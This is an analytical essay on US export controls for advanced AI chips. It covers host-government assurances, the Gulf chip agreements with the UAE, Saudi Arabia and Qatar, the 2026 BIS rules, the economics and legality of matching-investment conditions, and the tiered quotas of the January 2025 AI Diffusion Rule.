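End-use checks often require the host government's consent, since American officials have no right to search a building in Malaysia, for example. A company's agreement to inspections, which BIS also required in the 2024 program, does little good if the host government keeps the inspectors out. Since October 2022, BIS has been able to tighten restrictions on companies whose government prevents the checks, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China*. This is hard on companies that would have let the inspectors in, but it gives them a reason to lobby their government and keeps governments from protecting companies by obstructing inspectors.

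The next step is for the host government to change its own export law. Moving a restricted server from Malaysia to China without a license violates US law, but Malaysian customs officers need a local rule to stop the shipment. Singapore shows how a government can cooperate without taking this step. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that his government could facilitate American checks, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it promises firm action against businesses that use its territory to circumvent them. Its investigation of Megaspeed and other companies concerns possible false declarations when they bought servers, which are an offense under Singapore's law whether or not US rules allow the destination.

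The United States has previously rewarded governments that aligned their export controls with its own. In the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their restrictions through a committee called COCOM. The 1996 computer rule let companies reexport computers of any performance to and among COCOM's former members and cooperating countries without asking for permission, except that South Korea and Hong Kong had a ceiling of 10,000 million operations per second. Some senators want closer alignment today, and The Korea Times mentions proposals on allied restrictions among those under discussion. A parliament can repeal an aligned law, but a government that regrets its promise is more likely to leave the law in place and stop enforcing it, which is much harder for Washington to prove.

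A bilateral agreement can combine all of these promises and record what the United States gives in return, such as a number of chips. Alper and Nellis note that the Trump administration required assurances from Saudi Arabia before the country could buy advanced chips. A treaty binds a state under international law, while a joint statement may only express an intention, but the remedy for a violation is similar in practice. No court will order Portugal, for example, to return its servers, so the United States can only withhold further chips or retaliate in other areas. The agreement should therefore define what counts as a violation, who investigates it and how long the government has to correct it. Without these terms, US officials who learn that forty servers are missing would have to either ignore the problem or halt a project worth billions of dollars.

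Finally, a government can buy the chips itself, though none of the designs above requires this. The state then decides directly who uses the chips, and it can't blame a private company for a violation. But it also supervises itself, and US officials who want to punish the buyer have to confront a state. A privately owned data center may be safer if a regulator is willing to inspect it, even though the government is less involved.

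### How the 2024 program divided the work

The data center program combined promises by the company with promises by its government. The company had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, disclose any relationships with blacklisted organizations, describe its network architecture and the security at each site, and submit a plan showing how much computing power the various uses required. Approved companies had to report to BIS twice a year and could move chips within the country only between their own approved sites. BIS could also forbid them to provide computing power above set limits to countries of concern.

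BIS wanted assurances from the buyer's government about the safe and secure use of the technology. U.S. officials would also consider the country's export controls and whether it adhered to the multilateral export control regimes, and BIS noted that the assurances might cover these subjects too. Dividing the requests between the company and the government is sensible because the company controls what happens inside the data center, while the government controls what crosses the border.

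It is less clear whether a company could have won approval without its government. BIS wrote in the rule that the government "will need to" approach the two departments, but says on its website only that the program "may include" assurances. If the stricter wording applied, a government could have blocked a well-run data center by not replying to letters. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS removed the program in November 2026 but kept the older, general validated end-user program.

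### An order for 250,000 chips

The French company now orders 250,000 GB300 GPUs for its site in Portugal. They fill about 3,500 racks and draw up to 350 megawatts, not counting cooling and networks. In Bloomberg's version of the 2026 draft, the host government had to take part once an order reached 200,000 GPUs, so this order qualifies. The press accounts leave out most of the procedure, so the table marks which steps come from the draft and which are assumptions.

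| Step | Basis | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company signs a contract with a server supplier that depends on US permission | Assumed | Banks may not lend before the permission is certain, and the supplier may want a deposit |
| 2. The company discloses its business activities to the Commerce Department and seeks clearance | Draft for medium-sized orders, assumed here | Customers may object to the disclosure |
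| 3. The company asks the Portuguese government to take part | Host government's part from the draft, the request assumed | No ministry may feel responsible |
| 4. Portugal and the United States agree on security commitments | Commitments from the draft, the negotiation assumed | Elections, parliament or EU law |
| 5. Portugal makes a matching investment in US AI infrastructure | Draft | The draft set no ratio, so the two governments have to agree on an amount |
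| 6. The supplier applies for a license and US departments review it | License from the draft, the review assumed to follow existing practice | The departments may disagree |
| 7. The supplier ships the servers in batches | Assumed | The license may expire, or a newer chip may replace the GB300 |
| 8. US officials visit the site | Draft for installations up to 200,000 chips, assumed here | Portugal may object to the terms of access |

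The company can do little about steps 4 and 5. Portugal belongs to the European Union, where most goods move freely between member states and EU law governs exports of dual-use goods to the rest of the world. Portugal could promise to monitor the data center, but a promise that no chip would leave for Spain or Germany would be much harder to keep, and other members might object to it. The United States could negotiate with the EU as a whole, but that would involve 27 governments in one company's order.

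The investment requirement could be unfair to taxpayers in the buyer's country. Reuters and Bloomberg both describe the investment as coming from the foreign country. Portugal's taxpayers might therefore have to finance a data center in the United States so that a French company can earn money in Portugal. If Portugal's government passed the cost on to the company, the requirement would work like a surcharge on the chips. The government could also ask the United States to count private investments that Portuguese companies had already planned. That would be the cheapest option for everyone, but it would add little to what the United States would have received without the rule.

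However, the company could avoid both steps by putting 50,000 of the GPUs in Spain, because the threshold Bloomberg reported applied to each country separately. A host government that demanded too much or took too long would lose part of the project to its neighbor.

None of this applies today. Under the current rules, the company needs no license for Portugal as a destination, though the supplier has to find out who will use the computing power. The company would need a license if Chinese customers rented more than about 200 of the 250,000 GPUs (less than 0.1%). If it built in Malaysia instead, it would need a license from the start, and BIS would consider how well Malaysia enforces its export controls.

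### Whether a government can police what a company cannot

The main argument for involving governments is their legal powers. A government can search buildings, seize servers, compel witnesses to testify and prosecute people who lie on customs forms. Singapore's authorities barred Megaspeed's former top executive from re-entering the country, which no supplier could have done. Governments can also require information from every data center, including those that have never dealt with an American seller. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Officials could compare the two figures to detect missing chips. If a company imports 10,000 GPUs and its electricity use hardly rises, the GPUs are probably somewhere else.

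The host government may also have clearer authority than the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and that BIS supported a bill that would have extended its powers but has not become law. WilmerHale therefore sees some doubt about whether BIS has authority for all parts of the November rule. Malaysia doesn't have this problem, because it can regulate a data center on its own territory.

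But officials can't inspect goods that never enter their country. Wong said that most advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations elsewhere. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chips, while only about 1 percent of the chips were used there, according to Head Topics. This is because Nvidia records revenue by the location of the customer it bills, as Tom's Hardware notes in *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*. As the home government of many buyers, Singapore can follow the invoices, but its customs officers can't inspect servers that went directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

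Some countries also lack basic information about companies. Ryan Fedasiuk, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Brazil has less stringent rules on disclosing who operates a business. The reliability of a Brazilian assurance that no Chinese company is behind a buyer would depend on those records. Other evidence may be in the United States. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports a complaint by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Bureau of Investigation did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests. The ministry singled out the case of Super Micro, an American server supplier. Foreign governments usually give the assurances to Washington, but they may need American help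 to keep them.

The more serious problem is that the host government wants the data center. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. In early 2025, the United States asked it to track shipments of Nvidia chips, and the government set up a task force that included the trade and digital ministers. In the preceding year and a half, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had invested over $25 billion in Johor, the center of the industry. A regulator who investigated every Chinese tenant would have worked against an industry the government had courted.

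It was also not obvious that these tenants were doing anything wrong. The Straits Times writes that renting computing power to Chinese companies was not illegal before November 16, 2026. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already required a license for chips going to a data center used mainly by such a company, a reading that may surprise many companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A government that promised in 2024 to uphold American restrictions would not have known that its promise included this requirement. Assurances work best when they list specific duties, such as reporting imports or admitting inspectors, because the United States can change the meaning of a general promise to prevent misuse.

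The Megaspeed case provides limited evidence on whether sellers or governments act faster. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Singapore's police and customs began theirs in February 2025. The department requested records from Nvidia in May 2025. In June, Nvidia added Megaspeed to its list of customers it refuses to supply, and officials carried out their on-site check in Singapore. Investigations in both countries were still under way in November 2026. Nvidia could stop new deliveries at once because it didn't have to prove anything in court. But it acted only after officials had started asking questions, and it couldn't recover the chips it had already sold.

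This one case suggests, but doesn't prove, that governments are more useful for finding out what happened to chips than for deciding who should get them. Their promises add most on border checks, company registers and access for inspectors, where only a state can act. They add least to monitoring how customers use a data center's computing power from day to day, because the government would have to ask the operator for the logs.

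### Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion

The November 2026 BIS rule includes a threat meant to change the host government's interests. BIS will monitor which countries tolerate evasion of the controls and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a downgrade of the country's export control status, according to Legal 500. Foreign persons involved in evasion may be placed on the Entity List or temporarily banned from receiving exports, as Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* also reports.

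The policy of October 2022 punished companies when their governments obstructed inspections. The new threat applies to the whole country, and a government can incur the penalties without having signed an assurance. "Tolerating" evasion is a vague standard. It could mean that officials knew of smuggling and ignored it, or merely that they had too few inspectors to find it. None of the published summaries mentions a test for telling these apart, a warning period or a procedure for objections.

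BIS can carry out some of the threats quickly. It imposed the license requirement on the five countries without asking them, and it can add others. It can also grant a better status. In July 2026, BIS (2026) announced that it would significantly upgrade the United Arab Emirates, which makes the threat of a downgrade more credible. Import restrictions generally rest on other laws. The Commerce Secretary opened an investigation of semiconductor imports under one of them, a 1962 trade law on threats to national security, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. For a country that sells electronics to the United States, such restrictions could cost far more than losing a data center.

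Washington may hesitate to restrict imports from a country such as Malaysia, because doing so would hurt American buyers of Malaysian goods and thousands of Malaysian companies that have never handled an AI chip. A government that doubts the threat will carry on as before. The threat of license requirements is more credible because they would harm the United States less and apply to the same goods as the violation, though they would also affect honest buyers in the country.

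The threat works only if cooperation protects a country from the penalties, and Singapore has reason to question whether it does. Singapore investigated the suspected companies and took part in the American check on Megaspeed, but BIS still put it on the list of five. A day after the rule was announced, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. They acknowledged a "strong track record of cooperation" and agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access to American technology. BIS can argue that it based the list on the risk of diversion, not as a punishment, and that cooperation will count in Singapore's favor when it reviews individual applications. If Singapore's applications take as long as those from less helpful countries, other governments will have little reason to follow its example.

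## The agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Commerce Department had brought foreign governments into chip sales in the Gulf before it drafted a worldwide rule. During President Trump's visit to the region in May 2025, the United States reached understandings on AI with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Both countries wanted American chips and promised to invest in the United States.

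The UAE hopes to build an AI industry through G42, and Saudi Arabia through Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. G42, whose cloud division is Core42, is a state-backed group whose investors include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). In 2025 both countries were in country group D:4, so sellers needed a license to supply data-center chips to anyone there. The agreements didn't replace the licenses, but they made officials more willing to grant them.

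### Chips announced, approved and delivered

The largest chip numbers come from announced plans, which did not themselves authorize any seller to ship chips. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the preliminary agreement of 2025 would have let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Nvidia announced in May 2025 that Humain would start with 18,000 GB300s and buy several hundred thousand chips over five years.

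The approvals came in November 2025 and were much smaller. The United States authorized purchases of up to 35,000 chips for each country, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report. G42 and Humain were the buyers. The Commerce Department counted in equivalents of the GB300, so each company could buy computing power of

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP.

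The GPUs for one company would draw at most 49 megawatts. If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, G42's approval covered no more than 17.5 percent of the announced total.

An approval sets only the maximum number of chips, and the buyer may order fewer or wait for a newer model. Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, has announced that a first batch of American AI chips has arrived, according to a Gulf News headline that accompanies Ata (2026), *US eases export controls on UAE*. That batch could range from a few racks to most of the 35,000 approved chips.

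In November 2026 the United States made a similar agreement with Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) puts the limit at 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the U.S. government's new term for AI.) QAI, Qatar's national AI company, can receive up to 100,000 of them, and American companies can put up to 200,000 in data centers they operate in Qatar.

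| Country | Announced | Approved | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Hundreds of thousands | Up to 35,000 for G42 in November 2025. No numerical limit for approved recipients since July 2026 | A first batch |
| Saudi Arabia | Several hundred thousand over five years | Up to 35,000 for Humain in November 2025 | Unclear |
| Qatar | Same as approved | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | Agreement announced on November 23, 2026 |

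The "500,000" in WSJ's headline adds a US government limit to a business forecast. The government set a limit of 300,000 for Qatar, and Nvidia said its partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its GPUs in Israel by 2030.

The public knows little about the security terms. The department made the approvals for G42 and Humain conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. It gave slightly more detail when it announced the agreement with Qatar, which, "like prior deals with other countries in the region", covers physical access to the chips, remote access to their computing power and checks on who the customers are. BIS will monitor compliance. The safeguard plans for supercomputers in the 1990s covered roughly the same subjects. But the department has not disclosed how many customers a data center may leave unchecked, how often inspectors may visit or what happens after a violation,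 so outsiders can't judge how strict the terms are.

Under the 2026 draft, G42 and Humain, each approved for 35,000 chips, would have been in the middle range, which Reuters reported would require government assurances. Even Qatar might have avoided the strictest conditions in Bloomberg's version, which applied when one company owned more than 200,000 GB300s in one country. QAI may buy half that number, and several American companies can share the rest.

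### One dollar at home, one dollar in the United States

The UAE promised investment as well as security. When BIS eased the controls on the country in July 2026, it announced that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure (BIS, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). BIS gave no ratio, but press reports have described the condition as one dollar invested in the United States for every dollar spent in the UAE.

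In May 2025, the White House had described a different match, in which the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. The two versions could cost the UAE different amounts. If building costs 20 percent more in the United States, a data center the same size as a $10 billion site in Abu Dhabi would cost $12 billion. But "finance" could include a loan that an American builder repays with interest, which would cost the UAE very little.

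Under the dollar version of the condition, an investor with a $10 billion project in Abu Dhabi needs $20 billion. The investor owns whatever the second $10 billion buys, so the cost of the condition is the return the investor gives up by not putting that money in its best alternative. The second $10 billion should therefore not be added to the price of the chips, although it would exceed that price if chips accounted for $6 billion of the project (an assumption for illustration).

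Suppose the investor could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere on an equally risky investment. It puts $10 billion into an American data center, receives a yearly return and gets the $10 billion back after ten years. The cost in today's money is then

cost = $10 billion × (10% − actual return) × 6.14.

The last number is the value today of receiving one dollar a year for ten years, at an interest rate of 10 percent.

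| Yearly return in the United States | Cost in today's money | Compared with $6 billion of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 8% | $1.2 billion | 20% |
| 5% | $3.1 billion | 51% |
| 0%, but the investor gets its money back | $6.1 billion | 102% |
| The investor loses everything | $10 billion | 167% |

The condition doubles the price of the chips only if the American investment earns practically nothing for ten years. If the investment earns an ordinary return, the condition costs the investor little or nothing, and if the return is above 10 percent, the investor gains from it.

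Even so, an investment requirement isn't always cheaper than a fee. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. At that rate, $6 billion of chips would cost an extra $900 million, which the buyer or the seller would not get back. The matching investment costs just as much if it earns 8.5 percent a year instead of 10 percent. Because the match applies to the whole project, including buildings and power lines, even a small shortfall in the return can cost a lot.

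The table also leaves out the difficulty of finding the money. A fund with hundreds of billions of dollars can choose a data center in Texas over an office tower in London. A private company with $10 billion and no backing from a rich state might have to borrow the second $10 billion, and if banks refused, the same condition would stop the project. The investor also takes on more of the same risk, because its data centers in Abu Dhabi and Texas will probably lose value together if demand for AI falls.

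The effect of the match on the Gulf states depends largely on what they would have invested anyway. EnterpriseAM puts the UAE's general pledge to invest in the United States at $1.4 trillion. If the UAE can count data centers it would have financed under that pledge, the match costs it nothing and brings the United States nothing new. Official figures don't settle whether the investment would be new. BIS has described the UAE as a source of direct investment "valued at over $1 trillion" without separating money already spent from money promised.

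### Whether the law allows an investment condition

The statement of policy in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows controls that protect national security or significantly further US foreign policy, after the government has fully considered their effect on the American economy. In the same statement, Congress wrote that national security requires American leadership in technology. BIS can argue that a data center in Texas helps preserve that leadership, and that closer economic relations with a partner count as foreign policy.

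However, the act permits controls "only to the extent necessary" for these purposes. An investment in Texas doesn't make a shipment to Abu Dhabi safer, so officials who want to defend the condition have to rely mainly on foreign policy, or on the argument that the United States should keep a certain share of the world's computing power.

The act also prohibits BIS from charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application or similar request. Lawyers can read this ban narrowly or broadly.

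The fee provision, read narrowly, covers money that an applicant pays the U.S. government for handling an application. The UAE's investment isn't a payment to the U.S. government, and the investor keeps an asset. The applicant is usually the seller, such as Nvidia or a server maker, which pays nothing. The investment promise also comes from an agreement between two governments that covers far more than one license.

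On a broad reading, the ban covers any money that someone must spend to get a license, because "in connection with" is a wide phrase. The ban would offer little protection if BIS could avoid it by sending the money to a private American company instead of the Treasury. The seller's position doesn't matter much on this reading either, because a seller whose customer has to pay will sell less or lower its price.

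The narrow reading fits the wording better when the investor can choose the project and earn a market return, because buying and keeping shares isn't normally called paying a fee. The broad reading becomes much more convincing if US officials pick the project and the investor earns nothing. The investment would then cost $6.1 billion, by the arithmetic above, and be little different from a fee. Which reading fits better therefore depends on the details of the UAE's commitment, but neither government has published a ratio, a list of eligible projects or a minimum return.

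Another possible objection is that the Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. This objection is stronger against the 15 percent arrangement for China than against an investment, which produces no revenue for the government. It is also unclear how far the ban would apply to servers shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi.

The courts may never have to decide these questions, because Nvidia wants to sell the chips, the UAE wants to receive them, and both could lose more from a dispute with the Commerce Department than from the investment. BIS has also kept the condition out of its rule. The July 2026 press release mentions matching investments, but the rule issued the same day refers only to the 2025 framework and to access for the UAE "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout". A buyer challenging the condition would first have to prove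 that officials applied it.

### The rule of July 10, 2026

In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), BIS removed the UAE from groups D:4 and D:3, the latter for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and added it to A:5, the group of close partners. Exports of AI chips to A:5 countries normally don't need a license, but BIS still requires one for the UAE unless the recipient and all end users belong to an approved group.

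| Who will use the chips in the UAE | License for data-center chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | No |
| G42 and Core42 | No, until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| State-owned companies and government contractors | Yes, unless BIS approves them by name |
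| All other companies, including American ones | Yes, unless BIS approves them by name |

A ministry can receive H100s without a license, but a state-owned electricity company can't. If the ministry hires a contractor to run its data center, this permission doesn't extend to the contractor, so the seller needs to know whether the contractor only maintains the servers or counts as a recipient or user of them.

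It is less clear whether customers who rent computing power are end users. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods. A Dubai bank that rents 100 GPUs from Core42 uses them but never receives them. If the bank isn't an end user, Core42 can serve any number of unapproved customers with chips that came in without a license, though the limits for companies from China and other embargoed countries still apply. BIS probably intended this, since a cloud company that could serve only approved users would have few customers.

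Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls this an "entity-specific approval framework". A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must inform the company within five days of the decision. The Defense Department normally takes part in license reviews, but BIS didn't include it in this procedure. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for debate within the administration about companies like G42, whose licenses had been contentious.

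The list sets no limit on the number of chips and contains no security conditions. Before July, G42 could buy up to 35,000, and BIS could attach new conditions to the next license. Now G42 can buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it until April 2027, though the agreement between the two governments may still contain a limit. Under the list, G42 has more freedom over quantity than QAI in Qatar, which has a ceiling of 100,000.

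In *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs objected to how the press described the rule, saying that it widens access to license exceptions rather than removing license requirements. This is accurate for most of the goods involved, such as satellites and certain military items. Approved recipients can get them under the Strategic Trade Authorization exception, which has its own conditions and record-keeping duties. G42 and Core42 don't qualify for that exception, but their approval for AI chips goes further than an exception because the license requirement doesn't apply to them.

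BIS expected the whole rule to eliminate about 50 license applications a year, saving 25 hours of work and $950. The estimate covers only the roughly half hour it takes to fill in each form. It leaves out the cost of delay, so a company that has waited months for a license for billions of dollars of servers would put the savings higher.

### Reasons for the upgrade

BIS gave military, commercial and security reasons. The United States had designated the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and the UAE had supported Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. BIS also cited the UAE's investments and its position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East. On the risk of diversion, BIS praised the country's export control system and noted that a BIS export control officer works there with the local authorities.

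Only the last of these reasons bears directly on whether the chips will be diverted. Help against Iran is a good reason to reward a partner, and the law lets BIS consider foreign policy, but such help doesn't show whether a server in Dubai will end up in Shenzhen. BIS described the UAE as a trade hub whose connections smugglers might exploit.

The upgrade was also unusual. Freifeld reports that the UAE is the only member of group A:5 that doesn't belong to any of the multilateral export control regimes. These are groups of countries that agree on which sensitive goods to control. Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in A:5. The UAE's minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, told Gulf News that the decision reflected international confidence in his country's export controls. BIS did trust the UAE enough to allow satellite parts to be sent there under an exception, but it still wanted to approve most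 buyers of AI chips one by one.

Saudi Arabia received no comparable rule. It remains in Country Group D:4, so Humain needs a license for its chips, as does an American company that wants to build a data center in Riyadh. The official policy toward such applications is favorable, but the Saudi approval covers only 35,000 chips for Humain, and officials can refuse to approve more without changing any regulation.

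### G42's deadline

BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language and didn't know what would satisfy the condition. G42 could incorporate in Delaware within days. It could also sell a majority stake to an American company or put its most sensitive business under a separate American board. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

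Elsewhere in the rule, BIS calls the eight American companies "U.S.-headquartered", and the EAR's requirements generally depend on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A new certificate of incorporation would therefore probably not be enough. But BIS chose a different phrase for G42, perhaps to leave itself discretion.

A note to the list provides that the approval will automatically expire on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The approval could therefore lapse even if G42 has become an American company by then. A careful seller would wait for that notice before shipping anything after the deadline.

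Experts who spoke to EnterpriseAM saw three possible motives. The deadline may be meant to let Washington withdraw if American technology reaches China, or to give officials something to trade in negotiations over the UAE's investments. The administration may also want a stake in G42, like the one it took in the chipmaker Intel. The published text is consistent with all three. If security were the only concern, though, an ordinary review date would have been enough, and the nationality condition would have been unnecessary.

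The change could damage G42's business. The company sells "sovereign AI" to governments and large organizations in the Middle East and Africa that want to keep control of their data. American investigators with a warrant can demand data from US companies wherever the data is stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" the promise that these data centers are beyond the reach of US law. G42 said only that it already has substantial ties to the United States and will comply with all requirements.

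Washington could trust G42 more easily if it were an American company. US officials could then question its directors and seize its records without the UAE's help. The United States would also no longer need assurances about the company's ownership, because the government issuing the licenses would be G42's home government. The UAE would still have to let inspectors into the buildings.

### How the November 2026 rule treats the UAE

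Holland & Knight and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) agree that the November 2026 rule requires sellers to get a license for most advanced chips going to the UAE, unless the recipient and all end users are on the approved list. But they describe this provision in almost opposite ways. Holland & Knight list it among the new license requirements, while *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* reports that the rule preserves the UAE's favorable treatment.

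The difference comes from the text's history. Suppose a Dubai bank that isn't on the list wants to buy 500 H100s of its own.

- In June 2026, its supplier needed a license because the UAE was in group D:4.
- In August 2026, the UAE had left D:4. But the AI Diffusion Rule had put a worldwide license requirement for such chips into the EAR, and this was still on the books. BIS had stopped enforcing it for most countries and announced in the July rule that it would continue to enforce it for the UAE.
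- In December 2026, the worldwide requirement was gone, because the November rule had rescinded it. The supplier needs a license because the new text names the UAE.

The bank has needed a license all along. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule restored the older license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE was no longer in any of these groups, so if the rule hadn't named it separately, UAE buyers could have imported H100s as freely as German buyers. This is probably why BIS named it. In July, BIS had already named the UAE in the license requirement for weaker chips, which didn't depend on the worldwide requirement.

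The regulation does contain a new requirement, as Holland & Knight says, but the UAE has lost nothing, as Legal 500 says. Legal 500 also reports that BIS will review the application with a presumption of approval, which is more useful for the bank to know.

In one respect, the rules for the UAE are now stricter than those for countries that BIS considers a higher risk. An American company that isn't on the UAE list, such as a small cloud provider, needs a license to bring chips into the UAE, but in Malaysia it would be exempt if its supplier filed reports. The company can ask BIS to add it to the list, but the Commerce Secretary decides.

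### China and the concentration of computing power

The oldest objection to these agreements is that they could give China access to the chips. According to WSJ, the United States used to block large chip sales to the Gulf because it feared that the chips would end up in China. Chinese companies could also use the chips remotely as customers of G42, and this possibility was one reason for the disputes over G42's licenses.

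Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, repeated the concern when the July rule appeared. She cited reports about the diversion of sensitive technology to China. She also objected that the member of the UAE's royal family behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company connected to the Trump family. If officials had a private reason to favor G42, their judgment of the risk would be less reliable, and the July rule relies heavily on that judgment. The purchase doesn't show that G42 will pass chips to China.

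BIS answers that the UAE has committed to preventing diversion and that American officials are there to watch. A better answer is that approved companies remain subject to the restrictions on users and uses. Since November these include the limit on remote access, so G42 can't rent more than about 200 Blackwell Ultra GPUs to Chinese companies without a license. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also counts toward this limit any computing power used by a non-Chinese customer to train AI models for a Chinese company. If a data center can't or won't tell its supplier enough about its customers, the supplier must assume it needs a license.

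These restrictions cover most of what the critics fear, but they rely on the supplier to check G42's customers. When G42 had to apply for a license, several departments could check them before the chips shipped. The supplier earns more if it finds no problems, and officials may learn of one only after the chips are running in Abu Dhabi. They can refuse to renew G42's approval in April 2027, and this is perhaps the strongest protection that remains, but the threat will be much weaker if G42 has bought all the chips it needs by then.

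A different objection is that too much of the world's computing power could end up in the Gulf. The approvals for G42, Humain and Qatar add up to 370,000 chips. If all of them were GB300s, the GPUs would draw about 520 megawatts, which is within the range of a single very large site. The UAE's approved companies can add to this total without any numerical limit. A host government controls the data centers' land and electricity, whoever owns the servers. The data centers would also be within range of Iranian missiles, in a region where the United States has been at war since February 2026.

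Supporters can reply that American companies will run much of this capacity. They may install two thirds of Qatar's chips, and eight of the ten companies on the UAE's list are American. An American operator is subject to American courts and can cut off a customer on the US government's orders. This helps prevent misuse but doesn't protect against an air raid or a power cut.

The other reply is that matching investment, in which the UAE pays for one data center in the United States for each one at home, keeps its projects from shifting the balance of computing power away from the United States. This works only if the American data centers would not have been built otherwise, and it doesn't reduce the number of chips in the Gulf. Matching investment also gives the Gulf states a larger share of the American AI industry, which makes it harder for the United States to stop supplying them with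 chips. The UAE already invests in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and EnterpriseAM considers these holdings a source of leverage if Washington tries to force American ownership on G42.

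## The three country tiers and chip quotas of the January 2025 rule

The Biden administration tried to set chip numbers for the whole world in a single regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, whereas the United States later negotiated them with the Gulf states one country at a time. The administration announced the rule on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. The rule is the most detailed design that favors allies, because BIS published its full text, including thresholds and forms.

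The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send data-center chips to any country and treated three groups of countries differently.

| Group | Countries | Treatment of data-center chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allied countries | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | No individual license and no quota, if the buyer signs a certificate |
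| Middle group | Most of the world, such as India, Poland, Portugal, Singapore and Switzerland | Quotas, with several ways to get more chips |
| Embargoed countries | Country group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

The exemption for the 18 allied countries depended on both the chips' location and their owner. The buyer had to be in one of these countries, and its headquarters and ultimate parent had to be in one of them or in the United States. The buyer also had to promise in a certificate not to transfer the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent such companies enough computing power to train the most powerful closed models, which BIS defined as those trained with at least 10^26 operations. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

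A Polish company's data center in Berlin therefore didn't qualify, and neither did a German company's data center in Warsaw. Both companies could apply for a license, but their projects fell under two conflicting provisions. One set a presumption of approval for any shipment to an allied country or to a company headquartered in one. The other applied the quota to any shipment to a country outside the list and to any company headquartered outside it. Germany also had no quota against which BIS could have counted the Polish company's chips.

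### Routes to chips for the middle group

BIS set all the limits in TPP, and an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The quota for a country was therefore

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

The same division gives the other figures in the table.

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Who gets this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per calendar year | 1,700 | Each company |
| Country quota | 790 million for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | Each country |
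| Country quota after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion for 2025 to 2027 | Up to 100,000 | Each country |
| National validated end user | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Each approved company in each country |

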